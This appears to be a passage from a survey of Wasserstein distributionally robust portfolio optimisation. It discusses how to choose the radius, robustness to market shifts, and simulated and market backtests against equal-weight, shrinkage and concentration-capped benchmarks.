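A set that contains the truth with high confidence can be far larger than necessary. Lam and Qian (2019) explain why in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, using independent normal returns. For an equally weighted portfolio of 100 such assets, each with a weekly volatility of 2% and a mean of zero, the true VaR at 95% is 0.33%. An investor who instead protects against every return vector in a ball containing 95% of the probability must allow for a loss of 2.23%, nearly seven times as much. The ball is this large because it has to cover all 100 returns at once, although the portfolio's loss depends only on their average.

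In the experiment with ten industry portfolios, the usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% corresponded to δ = 55, 58 and 63. Gotoh and colleagues preferred values between 2 and 5 and called the high-confidence portfolios extremely conservative.

The main reply is that the guarantee can hold even if the Wasserstein ball does not contain the true distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a tutorial, confirms that a ball sized to contain the true distribution cannot shrink much faster than the original formula allows as the sample grows. But the smallest radius that keeps the guarantee often shrinks far faster. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) credits Jose Blanchet and co-authors with the first rule for choosing the radius under which the amount of data needed does not explode as assets are added.

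*Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) describes that rule. Like Hai and Nam's rule, it protects the choice of decision but not the risk figure. Its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, regardless of the number of assets. Other proofs cover the certificate, including one reported in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, where a radius of this order bounds the true loss of every decision at once, apart from a small remainder.

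A Kullback-Leibler divergence ball around the scenarios never contains a continuous true distribution, but Lam describes results in which the worst case over such a ball still bounds the true risk with high confidence. Some of these bounds are the tightest possible of their kind. However, Lam and Qian note that the size of these smaller balls can still grow in proportion to the number of decision variables, which for an investor are the portfolio weights, one per asset.

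The right amount of caution also depends on the guarantee the investor wants. In *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, Bennouna and Van Parys (2021) derive the best method for each of several out-of-sample guarantees, which differ in how fast the chance of a disappointing result must fall as data accumulate. The strictest guarantee leads to classical robust optimisation, an intermediate one to DRO with an entropy-based set, and the mildest to a penalty on variance. On this view, an investor who finds DRO too cautious may be asking for a stronger guarantee than needed.

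### Choosing the radius on the same history

The theorems give the rate at which the radius should shrink, but their constants depend on the unknown distribution. In practice, the investor tries several radii on held-back data or by resampling and keeps the one that does best. This is another optimisation over a finite sample, so it is also subject to the optimizer's curse. For example, if ten candidate portfolios had equal true risk and independent estimation errors, the lowest estimate would be about 1.5 standard errors too low on average.

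The bias is usually smaller than this, because neighbouring radii give similar portfolios whose estimates err together. Lam and Qian build on this point. Once the data and the type of ball are fixed, all the portfolios the investor could end up with lie on a path governed by one parameter, even if there are 100 weights. Their procedure has two phases:

1. Split the scenarios into two groups. Use one group to compute the robust decision for each of a list of radii.
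2. Use the other group to pick the best decision that meets the required risk limit with a stated confidence.

The investor then needs statistical margins only for the decisions on the list, not for every possible portfolio. Lam and Qian prove that the resulting guarantee depends only weakly on the number of assets. The drawback is that neither phase uses all the data, which is most harmful when scenarios are scarce and the penalty matters most.

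The choice of radius also depends on whether the investor wants a reliable risk figure or a better portfolio. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's resampling rule serves the first aim by picking the smallest radius with a reliable certificate. Picking the radius with the lowest risk on held-back data serves the second, and can give a much smaller radius. When Gotoh and colleagues tuned δ on expected utility alone, the best value was zero, which is plain optimisation. They recommend plotting the estimated mean against the estimated variance and choosing a point on the curve, which is a matter of judgement.

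### When the market changes

Testing on held-back data from the same history cannot detect a change in the distribution that has not yet happened. After such a change, the certificate is guaranteed to hold only if the new distribution lies inside the ball.

On the ten invented weeks, a radius of 0.5 points led to a portfolio with 3/8 of the money in A and a worst-case ES of 3.75%. If A then earned 0.4 points less in every week, the new distribution would be 0.4 points from the sample, inside the ball. The portfolio's ES would rise from 2.19% to 2.34%, well below the 3.75% worst case. If week 7 were instead a crash in which both assets lost 20%, the new distribution would be 3.3 points from the sample, outside the ball, and the portfolio's ES would be 10.75%, nearly three times the worst case.

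The natural response is to enlarge the ball. If the sample is within one distance of the old distribution, and the new distribution is within another distance of the old one, a ball around the sample with a radius equal to the sum of the two contains the new distribution. Past returns can help estimate the first distance, which reflects sampling error. They are little help in estimating how far the market might move, particularly if they come from calm years.

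A larger ball also improves the risk figure more than it improves the portfolio. With a radius of 3.3 points, the investor would hold half in each asset and have a certificate of 11%. In the crash, that portfolio's ES is exactly 11%, slightly worse than the 10.75% of the portfolio chosen with the smaller radius. Any long-only mix of A and B loses 20% in a week when both assets lose 20%.

Lam's theorem also assumes an unchanging market, so it is not evidence against robust methods when the market changes. Gotoh and colleagues argue that robust methods were meant to protect against a wrong model, and that average performance alone does not measure this protection. Their sensitivity measure describes small departures from the sample, though, so it supports robustness to gradual drift better than robustness to a crash. If a crash comes from many investors selling the same assets, the size of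 the change depends on the portfolios they hold, but the ball of distributions is fixed before anyone chooses a portfolio.

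## Tests of robust portfolios in simulation and on market data

Researchers who simulate a market know the true distribution of returns, so they can check both the robust risk figure and the robust portfolio against it. On market data, how well a robust portfolio appears to perform depends heavily on which other portfolios they compare it with.

### How performance changes with the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated the ten-asset market from their numerical example, in which each asset's yearly return is the sum of a common market movement and a random part specific to that asset. The average return rises in steps of 3 percentage points, from 3% for asset 1 to 30% for asset 10, and the risk also rises from each asset to the next. The investor again minimises the average loss plus ten times the ES, with a penalty on the largest weight, and cannot sell short. The researchers drew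 200 histories at each of three lengths, 30, 300 and 3,000 returns.

At all three lengths, the true value of the objective improved as the radius grew from zero, was best at a critical radius, and then worsened as the portfolio approached equal weights. Only someone who knows the true distribution can find the critical radius, but when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose the radius from the sample alone, the robust portfolios tended to do better than plain ones.

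Hsieh and Gan (2026), in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, found the same pattern for investors who maximise the average growth rate of their wealth. They simulated daily returns on ten assets, with 500 runs each for histories of 10, 100 and 500 days. The riskiest asset earned 0.5% a day on average and an equal-weight portfolio earned 0.14%, so a growth investor should concentrate their holdings. But robust optimisation with a moderate radius beat plain optimisation at every length of history. At large radii performance fell, and longer histories helped little because the lowest possible returns then mattered more than the data.

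Hsieh and Gan also prove that limits on possible returns change which portfolio the robust investor chooses as the radius grows. Once the ball contains every distribution within the limits, the investor puts all the money in the asset with the highest minimum return. If every asset has the same minimum, as in their simulation, all long-only portfolios are equally good in the worst case. Without such limits, the portfolio approaches equal weights as the radius grows.

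A third experiment has no critical radius. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, minimised ES at the 95% level on 60 simulated months of returns for ten assets, then measured the ES of the chosen portfolio on 10,000 new draws. These are averages over 50 histories:

| Radius | Out-of-sample ES |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain optimisation) | 3.21% |
| 0.0005 | 3.16% |
| 0.001 | 3.07% |
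| 0.005 | 2.74% |
| 0.01 | 2.58% |
| 0.05 | 2.47% |

At the largest radius, the ES is 23% lower than under plain optimisation. Noguer i Alonso quotes a fall of 22%, measured from the radius of 0.0005. But the ten assets in this market are independent and have the same average return and volatility, so equal weights are the true best portfolio, with an ES of about 2.5%, and a penalty that pulls towards them can only help. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of robustness when the investor's implicit guess about the best portfolio is exactly right.

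### The risk figure in simulated markets

In Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's experiment, the in-sample figure from plain optimisation was too good on average, especially with short histories. The robust certificate was usually conservative. Its reliability, the share of the 200 runs in which the true value was no worse than the certificate, rose with the radius and climbed steeply towards 100% near the critical radius.

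As the radius grew, the portfolio kept improving while the certificate was still sometimes wrong, and began to get worse once the certificate was almost always right. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this in all their simulations but could not explain it theoretically. The two turning points matched only approximately, because choosing the radius for the best performance could make the certificate less reliable.

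They also corrected the in-sample risk figure from plain optimisation, resampling the history to estimate the smallest amount to add so that the total would cover the true value with a probability of 90% or 75%. The corrected figure covered the true value at close to the target rate. The robust certificates, with radii chosen by the same kind of resampling, covered it noticeably more often than their targets required. In this market, an investor can therefore get a reliable risk figure without changing the portfolio, which weakens the argument for optimising against a worst case merely to correct the figure.

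Hsieh and Gan found that the reliability of their certificate also increased with the radius and the length of the history. In both experiments, the scenarios were independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as the theoretical guarantee requires, so neither experiment tested the certificate after a change in the market.

### Choosing the radius from the data

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared two ways of choosing a radius for performance. The holdout method computes portfolios at different radii from 80% of the history, tests them on the other 20% and keeps the one with the best result. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this with each fifth of the history held back in turn, then solves the problem on all the data with the average of the five chosen radii. Cross-validation gave slightly better portfolios and much more reliable certificates, but needed five times as much computation.

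Noguer i Alonso tested a rule that sets the radius without holding back any data. The rule uses the Bayesian posterior distribution of the market's parameters, so the radius is larger when the sample leaves more doubt about them. The test used simulated US shares whose returns depend on three common factors, and compared this rule with one that picked the radius that did best on 24 held-back months. The table shows how far each portfolio's true ES exceeded the ES at the best possible radius, on average, in basis points.

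| Assets | Months of data | Radius from held-back months | Radius from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 126 | 3 |
| 25 | 60 | 109 | 7 |
| 50 | 60 | 129 | 7 |
| 25 | 120 | 84 | 4 |

The posterior rule was close to the best radius in every case, and its radius tended to be large in the same samples where the best radius was large. The twenty-four months of held-back data contain about one month in the worst 5%, so they give little information about ES at that level. The test shows that the posterior rule is a good way to choose among robust portfolios, but not that these portfolios are better than simpler ones.

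### Robust portfolios on Dow Jones shares

Noguer i Alonso then backtested complete methods on 25 members of the Dow Jones index, using monthly returns from 1996 to 2024. Every month, each method chose long-only weights using the latest 60 months of returns. The Sharpe ratios below are annualised and treat the risk-free rate as zero.

| Method | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio after costs of 0.2% | ES at 95%, monthly | Monthly turnover |
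|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.760 | 0.756 | 9.9% | 4% |
| Mean-variance with shrinkage | 0.745 | 0.702 | 10.6% | 30% |
| Plain mean-variance | 0.639 | 0.540 | 13.1% | 76% |
| Robust mean-variance, radius from held-back months | 0.652 | 0.552 | 12.6% | 77% |
| Robust mean-variance, radius from the posterior | 0.672 | 0.617 | 11.3% | 38% |
| Robust ES | 0.687 | 0.551 | 10.8% | 86% |

Robust optimisation seems to improve modestly on plain mean-variance optimisation. The version with the posterior radius had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio, a lower ES and half the turnover. But robustness seems to fail against equal weights, since even the portfolio designed for the lowest worst-case ES had a higher ES than the equal-weight portfolio.

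None of the Sharpe ratio differences that Noguer i Alonso tested was statistically significant. The equal-weight portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.108 higher than that of the robust portfolio tuned on held-back months, with a 95% interval from −0.038 to 0.245. Even with almost three decades of returns, the test could not detect differences smaller than about 0.10 to 0.15. The study used companies that were in the index when it was conducted, so every method benefited from hindsight about which companies would thrive. For that reason, Noguer i Alonso considers the ranking of the methods more trustworthy than their performance levels.

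In simulation, the robust mean-variance portfolio did clearly better with the posterior radius than with the radius from held-back months. On the Dow Jones shares, however, the posterior radius's lead in Sharpe ratio was 0.019, with an interval from −0.086 to 0.131.

In a simulated market of 50 assets, which has no survivorship problem, the robust portfolios again did better than plain mean-variance and worse than equal weights. The Sharpe ratio was 0.497 for equal weights, between 0.314 and 0.341 for the three robust methods, and 0.275 for plain mean-variance. Shrinkage, which was nearly as good as equal weights on the Dow Jones shares, had a ratio of only 0.277.

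### Three tests that favour robust portfolios

Hsieh and Gan ran a much larger test, with 475 US shares and a risk-free asset. At the end of each month from December 2020 to November 2025, they computed portfolio weights and held them for the next month. They used only that month's daily returns to compute the weights, so there were more than 20 assets for every scenario.

| Portfolio | Total return over five years | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak |
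|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain optimisation | 518% | 46% | 0.95 | 38% |
| Robust, radius 0.0001 | 477% | 45% | 0.93 | 38% |
| Robust, radius 0.001 | 281% | 43% | 0.76 | 38% |
| Robust, radius 0.01 | 364% | 29% | 1.11 | 27% |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 110% | 19% | 0.71 | 28% |
| Robust, radius 1 | 81% | 16% | 0.63 | 20% |
| Equal weights, bought and held | 83% | 16% | 0.63 | 20% |
| S&P 500 fund | 98% | 17% | 0.70 | 25% |

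The portfolio with a radius of 0.01 had the highest Sharpe ratio, and kept that lead over the other rebalanced portfolios when Hsieh and Gan deducted trading costs of up to 0.3%. But the other four radii did worse than plain optimisation, and nobody could have known in 2020 which of the five would do best. With five years of returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.45. Even for two portfolios with a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, so a lead of 0.16 could easily be luck.

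The shares also had to have complete price records for the whole period, which excluded companies that disappeared. Hsieh and Gan say they were testing whether monthly optimisation at this scale is practical, not how an investor would have fared. The average solution took 0.065 seconds, so monthly optimisation is clearly practical at this scale.

Cai and Song (2026), in *Robust enhanced index tracking portfolio selection under distributional uncertainty*, test robust models on market data for an investor who wants to beat an index by a chosen margin. The models minimise a mix of the worst-case average loss and the worst-case shortfall against that target, and require a minimum worst-case return. They report that these models achieved higher final wealth and higher values on three ratios of return to risk than the index, an equally weighted portfolio, robust mean-variance models and robust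 variance models.

One version of the model takes the average returns and covariances as known and allows any distribution that has them. For portfolios that beat the target on average, the worst-case average squared shortfall is then the variance of the gap between portfolio and target. So this version protects against distributions with unusual shapes, but not against errors in the averages, which cause most of the trouble in mean-variance portfolios. Cai and Song's more general version also lets the averages and covariances vary. The competing methods named in their summary do not include the same model without a worst case, so the results don't show how much of the model's advantage came from robustness and how much from aiming to beat an index.

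*Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (Akkaya, Yayla and colleagues, 2026) compares a robust model with its non-robust version. Both models apply a fixed penalty for each asset held, which keeps the number of assets small. The robust model must also reach the required return for every set of expected returns in an ellipsoid. In tests on 100 portfolios of US shares, which the paper describes as preliminary, robustness could improve performance relative to risk.

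Their formulas suggest where the improvement might come from. For any fixed set of assets, the robust investor holds the same mix as the plain one but puts H/(H − γ) times as much money in it, to reach the required return even in the worst case. Here H is the best Sharpe ratio the assets offer on the estimates and γ is the size of the ellipsoid. With H = 0.20 and γ = 0.05, the robust investor puts in a third more money.

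Putting more money in the same mix does not change its Sharpe ratio, so any improvement has to come from holding different assets or from changing the amount invested over time. The formulas also imply that, at the same penalty per asset, the robust investor holds at least as many assets as the plain one. Better diversification could therefore explain the gain, even if the robust method gave no protection against errors in expected returns. The results should also be read with caution because the 100 portfolios group shares by size and book-to-market ratio, and Li found that optimised rules do unusually well on such data.

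### Robustness as a cap on concentration

*Wasserstein penalisation as an endogenous breadth constraint in penalised mean-variance portfolio selection* (Chen, 2026) examines whether a robust portfolio differs at all from an ordinary one with a limit on concentration. It measures concentration by the effective number of holdings, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten equal holdings give a value of 10. A portfolio with half its money in one share and the rest spread over many others gives slightly less than 4.

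Suppose a robust investor maximises an ordinary objective minus a penalty on the length of the weight vector, and the resulting portfolio x* has length h. Any portfolio of length at most h has no larger a penalty than x*. If one of them had a better ordinary objective, it would also beat x* on the robust objective, which is impossible because x* maximises that objective. So x* is the best portfolio, by the ordinary objective, among all those of length at most h. An investor who knew h in advance could find x* without an ambiguity set, by maximising the ordinary objective with length capped at h, which limits concentration.

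In the example of ten invented weeks, the robust method with a radius of 0.5 percentage points put 3/8 of the money in A and 5/8 in B. Plain ES minimisation would put 8/9 in B, but it gives the same portfolio as the robust method if the investor limits each holding to 5/8.

The argument needs only an ordinary objective plus a penalty, so it also covers Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's formula for the average loss and ES, provided that returns can take any value. In that case the cap applies to the largest weight. A well-chosen position limit would have produced the same gains in their simulations.

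The equivalence does not cover every robust formulation. Chen distinguishes three mean-variance versions that researchers often treat as the same:

- The penalised form subtracts the penalty from the objective. It is equivalent to a cap.
- The return-floored form leaves the objective alone but subtracts the penalty from the average return before comparing it with the required return.
- The exact form, which Chen takes from a 2022 paper by Blanchet, L. Chen and Zhou, puts the penalty in both places.

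A two-asset example from Chen shows why the return-floored form is different. The assets have estimated returns of 0 and 2, variances of 1 and 3, and no correlation. The investor maximises return minus variance and requires a return of 1. The best portfolio puts half in each asset and just meets the requirement. With a radius of 0.5, that portfolio's return falls below 1 after the penalty, so the investor has to put about 69% in the second asset. The robust portfolio is more concentrated than the original, so no cap on concentration can reproduce it. The exact form has both effects, because it acts like a cap combined with a stricter required return.

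On Chinese shares, the three forms produced very different portfolios at the same radius. The penalised form gave about 7 effective holdings, the exact form about 31, and the return-floored form between 1 and 2. A result for one form is therefore not evidence about the others.

### The concentration-matched test on Chinese shares

Chen used daily returns on 255 shares in mainland China between March 2018 and January 2024, divided into 14 overlapping panels of 648 trading days. Each portfolio was long-only, with weights set from 60 days of data and returns measured over the next ten days. Chen compared the penalised robust portfolio with plain optimisation under a concentration cap, and fixed the cap before looking at those 60 days. Setting the cap at the robust portfolio's own concentration would have made the two portfolios identical, by the theorem.

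One type of cap tracked the robust portfolio's concentration in earlier periods, and the other aimed to keep the effective number of holdings constant. The table gives the robust portfolio's remaining lead over the capped portfolio in basis points a day. The brackets give the share of the robust portfolio's gain over equal weights that the capped portfolio recovered. The figures are medians over six panels, so the shares are approximate.

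| Compared with | Radius 0.1 percentage points | Radius 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 45.7 | 34.6 |
| Cap at 20 effective holdings | 26.7 (42%) | 14.9 (57%) |
| Cap at 50 effective holdings | 34.5 (25%) | 23.0 (34%) |
| Cap at the average of past concentration | 7.7 (83%) | 8.9 (74%) |
| Cap at the previous period's concentration | 7.0 (85%) | 7.4 (79%) |

Chen concludes that a cap based on past concentration recovers about five sixths of the robust portfolio's gain. That is true at the smaller radius, but at the larger one the share is closer to three quarters. The constant caps did worse, largely because they spread the money far more widely than the robust portfolio did. At the smaller radius, the robust portfolio had about six effective holdings in a typical period, but the number ranged from about two to nine across periods.

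Chen attributes the remaining lead of 7 to 11 basis points to letting the concentration respond to the current data. The lead probably doesn't come from guarding against a worst case. Chen also compared the robust portfolio with other benchmarks on all 14 panels, using five-day holding periods, and plain mean-variance optimisation with no cap did slightly better than the robust portfolio.

| Robust portfolio's lead, in basis points a day | Radius 0.1 percentage points | Radius 1 percentage point |
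|---|---|---|
| Over equal weights | +29.8 | +24.6 |
| Over plain mean-variance | −0.6 | −5.3 |
| Over the return-floored form | −2.1 | −4.8 |
| Over plain mean-variance with an identical cap | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The robust portfolio beat equal weights because it was optimised and concentrated, and the penalty reduced that lead. Limits on single positions also reduced it. When Chen capped each share at 10%, the lead over equal weights fell from about 29 basis points to 8.7, and with a 5% cap it fell to 5.7.

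The lead of 46 basis points a day, which would add up to more than 100% a year, did not last. From March 2018 to October 2020, the robust portfolio with the smaller radius beat equal weights by 50 basis points a day. From June 2021 to January 2024 it trailed them by 4.6 basis points a day, a gap small enough to be chance. The test of past concentration used the first six panels, which appear to lie mostly in the earlier, favourable period. The five-sixths figure may therefore describe how much of an unusually large gain a capped portfolio captures, and it comes from one market and one set of stocks.

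Chen also ran a simulation with 255 assets and 60 days, where the true best portfolio was known. The table gives the median loss relative to that portfolio, as a percentage of the best portfolio's objective value. A loss above 100% means that the tested portfolio's objective value was negative.

| Portfolio | Median loss |
|---|---|
| Robust, exact form | 83% |
| Minimum variance with matching concentration | 83% |
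| Equal weights | 91% |
| Robust, penalised form with a large radius | 296% |
| Robust, penalised form with a radius from held-back data | 471% |
| Plain mean-variance | 548% |

The order is similar to that in the Dow Jones results, where the robust mean-variance portfolios lay between plain optimisation and equal weights. A non-robust portfolio with the right concentration did as well as the best robust one, which also supports Chen's main point.

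### Why the benchmark decides the verdict

On the same Chinese shares and at the same radius, the robust portfolio did about 25 basis points a day better than equal weights and about 5 worse than plain optimisation. The method could therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on which comparison a paper reported. An equal-weight portfolio ignores the data, spreads the money as widely as possible and uses no worst case, so a robust portfolio could beat it because of any of these differences. In a market where concentrated portfolios happened to do well, almost any optimiser would beat equal weights.

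To credit a gain to worst-case optimisation, a researcher needs to compare the robust portfolio with a plain version of the same model that has the same objective, data and limits on the weights. This comparison is not enough, because the plain portfolio is usually more concentrated. Chen's remedy is to add a second plain portfolio with the same effective number of holdings as the robust one. The two-column table for past concentration shows why the researcher must fix the cap beforehand.

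Chen proposes a longer list of things that every such study should report. The most important of the others are:

- equal weights and portfolios based on shrinkage, since these are cheap alternatives that an investor could use instead;
- a rule for the radius that the researcher chose before seeing the results;
- turnover and trading costs, measured in the same way for every portfolio;
- the effective number of holdings, so that readers can see how much the portfolios differ in concentration.

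Tests should also examine separate periods, as the Chinese results show, and use the shares that an investor could have chosen at the time, as the Dow Jones and S&P 500 tests show.

By these standards, Noguer i Alonso's Dow Jones test is the most complete of the market tests outside China. It includes equal weights, shrinkage and plain mean-variance, accounts for costs, and tests two rules for choosing the radius without hindsight. It lacks a benchmark with matched concentration and a plain ES portfolio to compare with the robust ES one. Hsieh and Gan include plain optimisation, equal weights and costs, but their best result depends on choosing the radius with hindsight.

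The market tests also concentrate on returns, volatility and Sharpe ratios. Noguer i Alonso, Hsieh and Gan, and Chen do not report how often the robust risk figure on market data was high enough to cover the risk that followed. A rolling backtest could measure this by recording the certificate at each date and comparing it with the ES of the portfolio's later returns. But a year of monthly returns has at most one month in its worst 5%, so a useful check would need daily returns or would have to pool many dates, and the pooled losses would cluster in the same few crises.
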